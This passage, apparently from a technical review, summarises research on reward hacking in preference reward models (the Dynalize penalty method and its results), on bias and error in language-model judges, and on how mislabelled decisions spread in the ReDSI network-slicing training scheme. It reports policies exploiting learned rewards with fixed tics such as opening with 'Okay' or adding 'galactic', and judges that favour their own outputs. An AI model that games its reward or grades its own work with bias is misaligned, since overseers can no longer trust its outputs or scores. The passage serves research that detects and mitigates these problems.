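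For the smallest model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so this result doesn't determine the exact formula. The best gain still grew slowly with $M$ when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels.

These were the gains at the best stopping point, which the researchers found using the large model. An operator has no such model for judging results, and $p$ is hard to estimate for a real system. The experiment also selected only among existing answers and did not train a policy.

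In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used reward models fitted to human preferences to train a 35-billion-parameter language model on mental health counselling and story writing. Each run had 200 training steps with 512 responses per step.

Their method, Dynalize, looks for exploits while training is under way. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and describes any undesirable pattern that the reward model seems to favour. A smaller model then checks every new response for the patterns on the list, and the training reward becomes

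$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5\sum_{j} h_j(x,y)$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the learned score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows pattern $j$ and 0 otherwise. The system drops a penalty when none of the sampled responses trigger it.

The researchers measured quality with separate benchmarks:

| Task | Learned score only, best | Learned score only, final | Dynalize, best | Dynalize, final |
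|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Story writing | 58.9 | 54.8 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the learned score kept rising while quality fell. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay" and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The language model that proposed the penalties also graded the counselling benchmark, which could have biased the result. However, Dynalize had a similar advantage when a different model, Kimi K3, did the grading.

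Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 comparisons that targeted the known exploits to the original 30,000 and trained the policy again. Quality still rose and then fell, and the policy found mostly different exploits. The two reward models were almost equally accurate on test comparisons, at 78.5% and 78.6%, so accuracy on ordinary data did not help predict the exploits.

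Dynalize can only penalise a pattern after it has appeared in several responses, and quality still fell slightly from its peak. In a network controller, the pattern might be giving the same slice too few resources every evening, and users would already have felt the effects by the time it was common enough to detect.

### How reliable are language-model judges?

ReDSI's Reflector has to find the bad decisions in a record of 300 steps, a kind of task that language models can be poor at. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 on records of failed language-model agents. When the models simply read the whole record, they identified the faulty step only 2–4% of the time. AgentScope, a method that first organises the record into a more abstract description of the agent's behaviour, raised this to 28–31%. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports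 that step-by-step labels from people are costly and often ambiguous, so they can't easily replace a model's diagnosis.

These figures make it risky to assume that a capable model will assign blame correctly just because it has the full record. They can't be used directly as the Reflector's error rate, because the Reflector grades each decision separately and sees measurements after every step.

Judges can also favour their own work. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could worsen it.

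The bias can be small. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters score the same stories. The models only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family, but a judge's character did affect the score it gave the same story.

ReDSI's Actor and Reflector come from different model families, which should limit favouritism based on model family. But the Actor's new output counts as good only if it matches the Reflector's proposal, so the Reflector's preferences matter even without that favouritism. Replacing the Reflector with another model could change the balance between efficiency and stability even if the stated goal stays the same.

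### How one wrong label spreads in ReDSI

In the invented slicing run, the Reflector rejected the cut from six resource blocks to four at step 120 and proposed keeping six, although five could have carried all the traffic. The handcrafted reward over steps 120 to 124 was −145 with the actual cut. If every packet had arrived on time, it would have been about 136 with six blocks and 153 with five, so the Reflector's proposal was much better than the cut but not the best choice.

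ReDSI cannot find this out because it never tries the proposed action in the network. One of the Actor's four new outputs chose five blocks, but it counts as bad because it doesn't match the proposal exactly. KTO then makes the Actor less likely to choose five blocks at this step and, because all situations share the same parameters, probably in similar traffic too.

The proposal stays fixed for the next five rounds, which add optimisation but no information about the network. If the operator later recorded a new run, the error in one label would have left it with few five-block decisions, and the Reflector would have little evidence for correcting that error. Li and colleagues trained on only one record, so they did not test this last stage.

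Wrongly marking a good decision False does more damage than wrongly marking a bad one True. If the Actor is confident, all four new outputs may repeat the good decision, which gives five bad examples in that round, including the original. A bad decision wrongly marked True gives only one good example, because ReDSI doesn't sample new outputs for it. The weights can widen the difference. With the 290 good and 130 bad examples in the earlier illustration, each bad example counts 2.2 times as much as a good one, so the five bad examples together carry 11 times the weight of the one good example.

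The Reflector's labels were useful overall, since the trained Actor made about a third fewer reallocations without losing efficiency. But Li and colleagues don't report how many labels were wrong. A Reflector that gave too much weight to stability would also have reduced reallocations, so that improvement alone can't show that its weighting was right.

The simplest fix is to discard near misses, such as any output within one block of the proposal, instead of marking them bad. The five-block output would then not have been marked bad. However, one block can matter a lot near the limit of a slice's capacity. Here, four blocks caused late packets, and five would not have.

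Recording a fresh run after each round would give the Reflector data on the effects of its advice. Six runs would take 1,800 steps, far fewer than the 480,000 that the reinforcement learning agents used, but they would require six times as much grading, and any fixed bias in the Reflector would remain. Adding a second judge from another model family and keeping only the labels on which both agree could remove some errors, but not those that both judges make.

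An operator with a good simulator could check a random sample of labels by replaying those steps with the original action, the proposal and the allocations in between. If 6 of 30 labels were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 39%. The check would measure the consequences of each action directly, but the operator would still have to decide how many reallocations are as bad as one violation before judging any label wrong.
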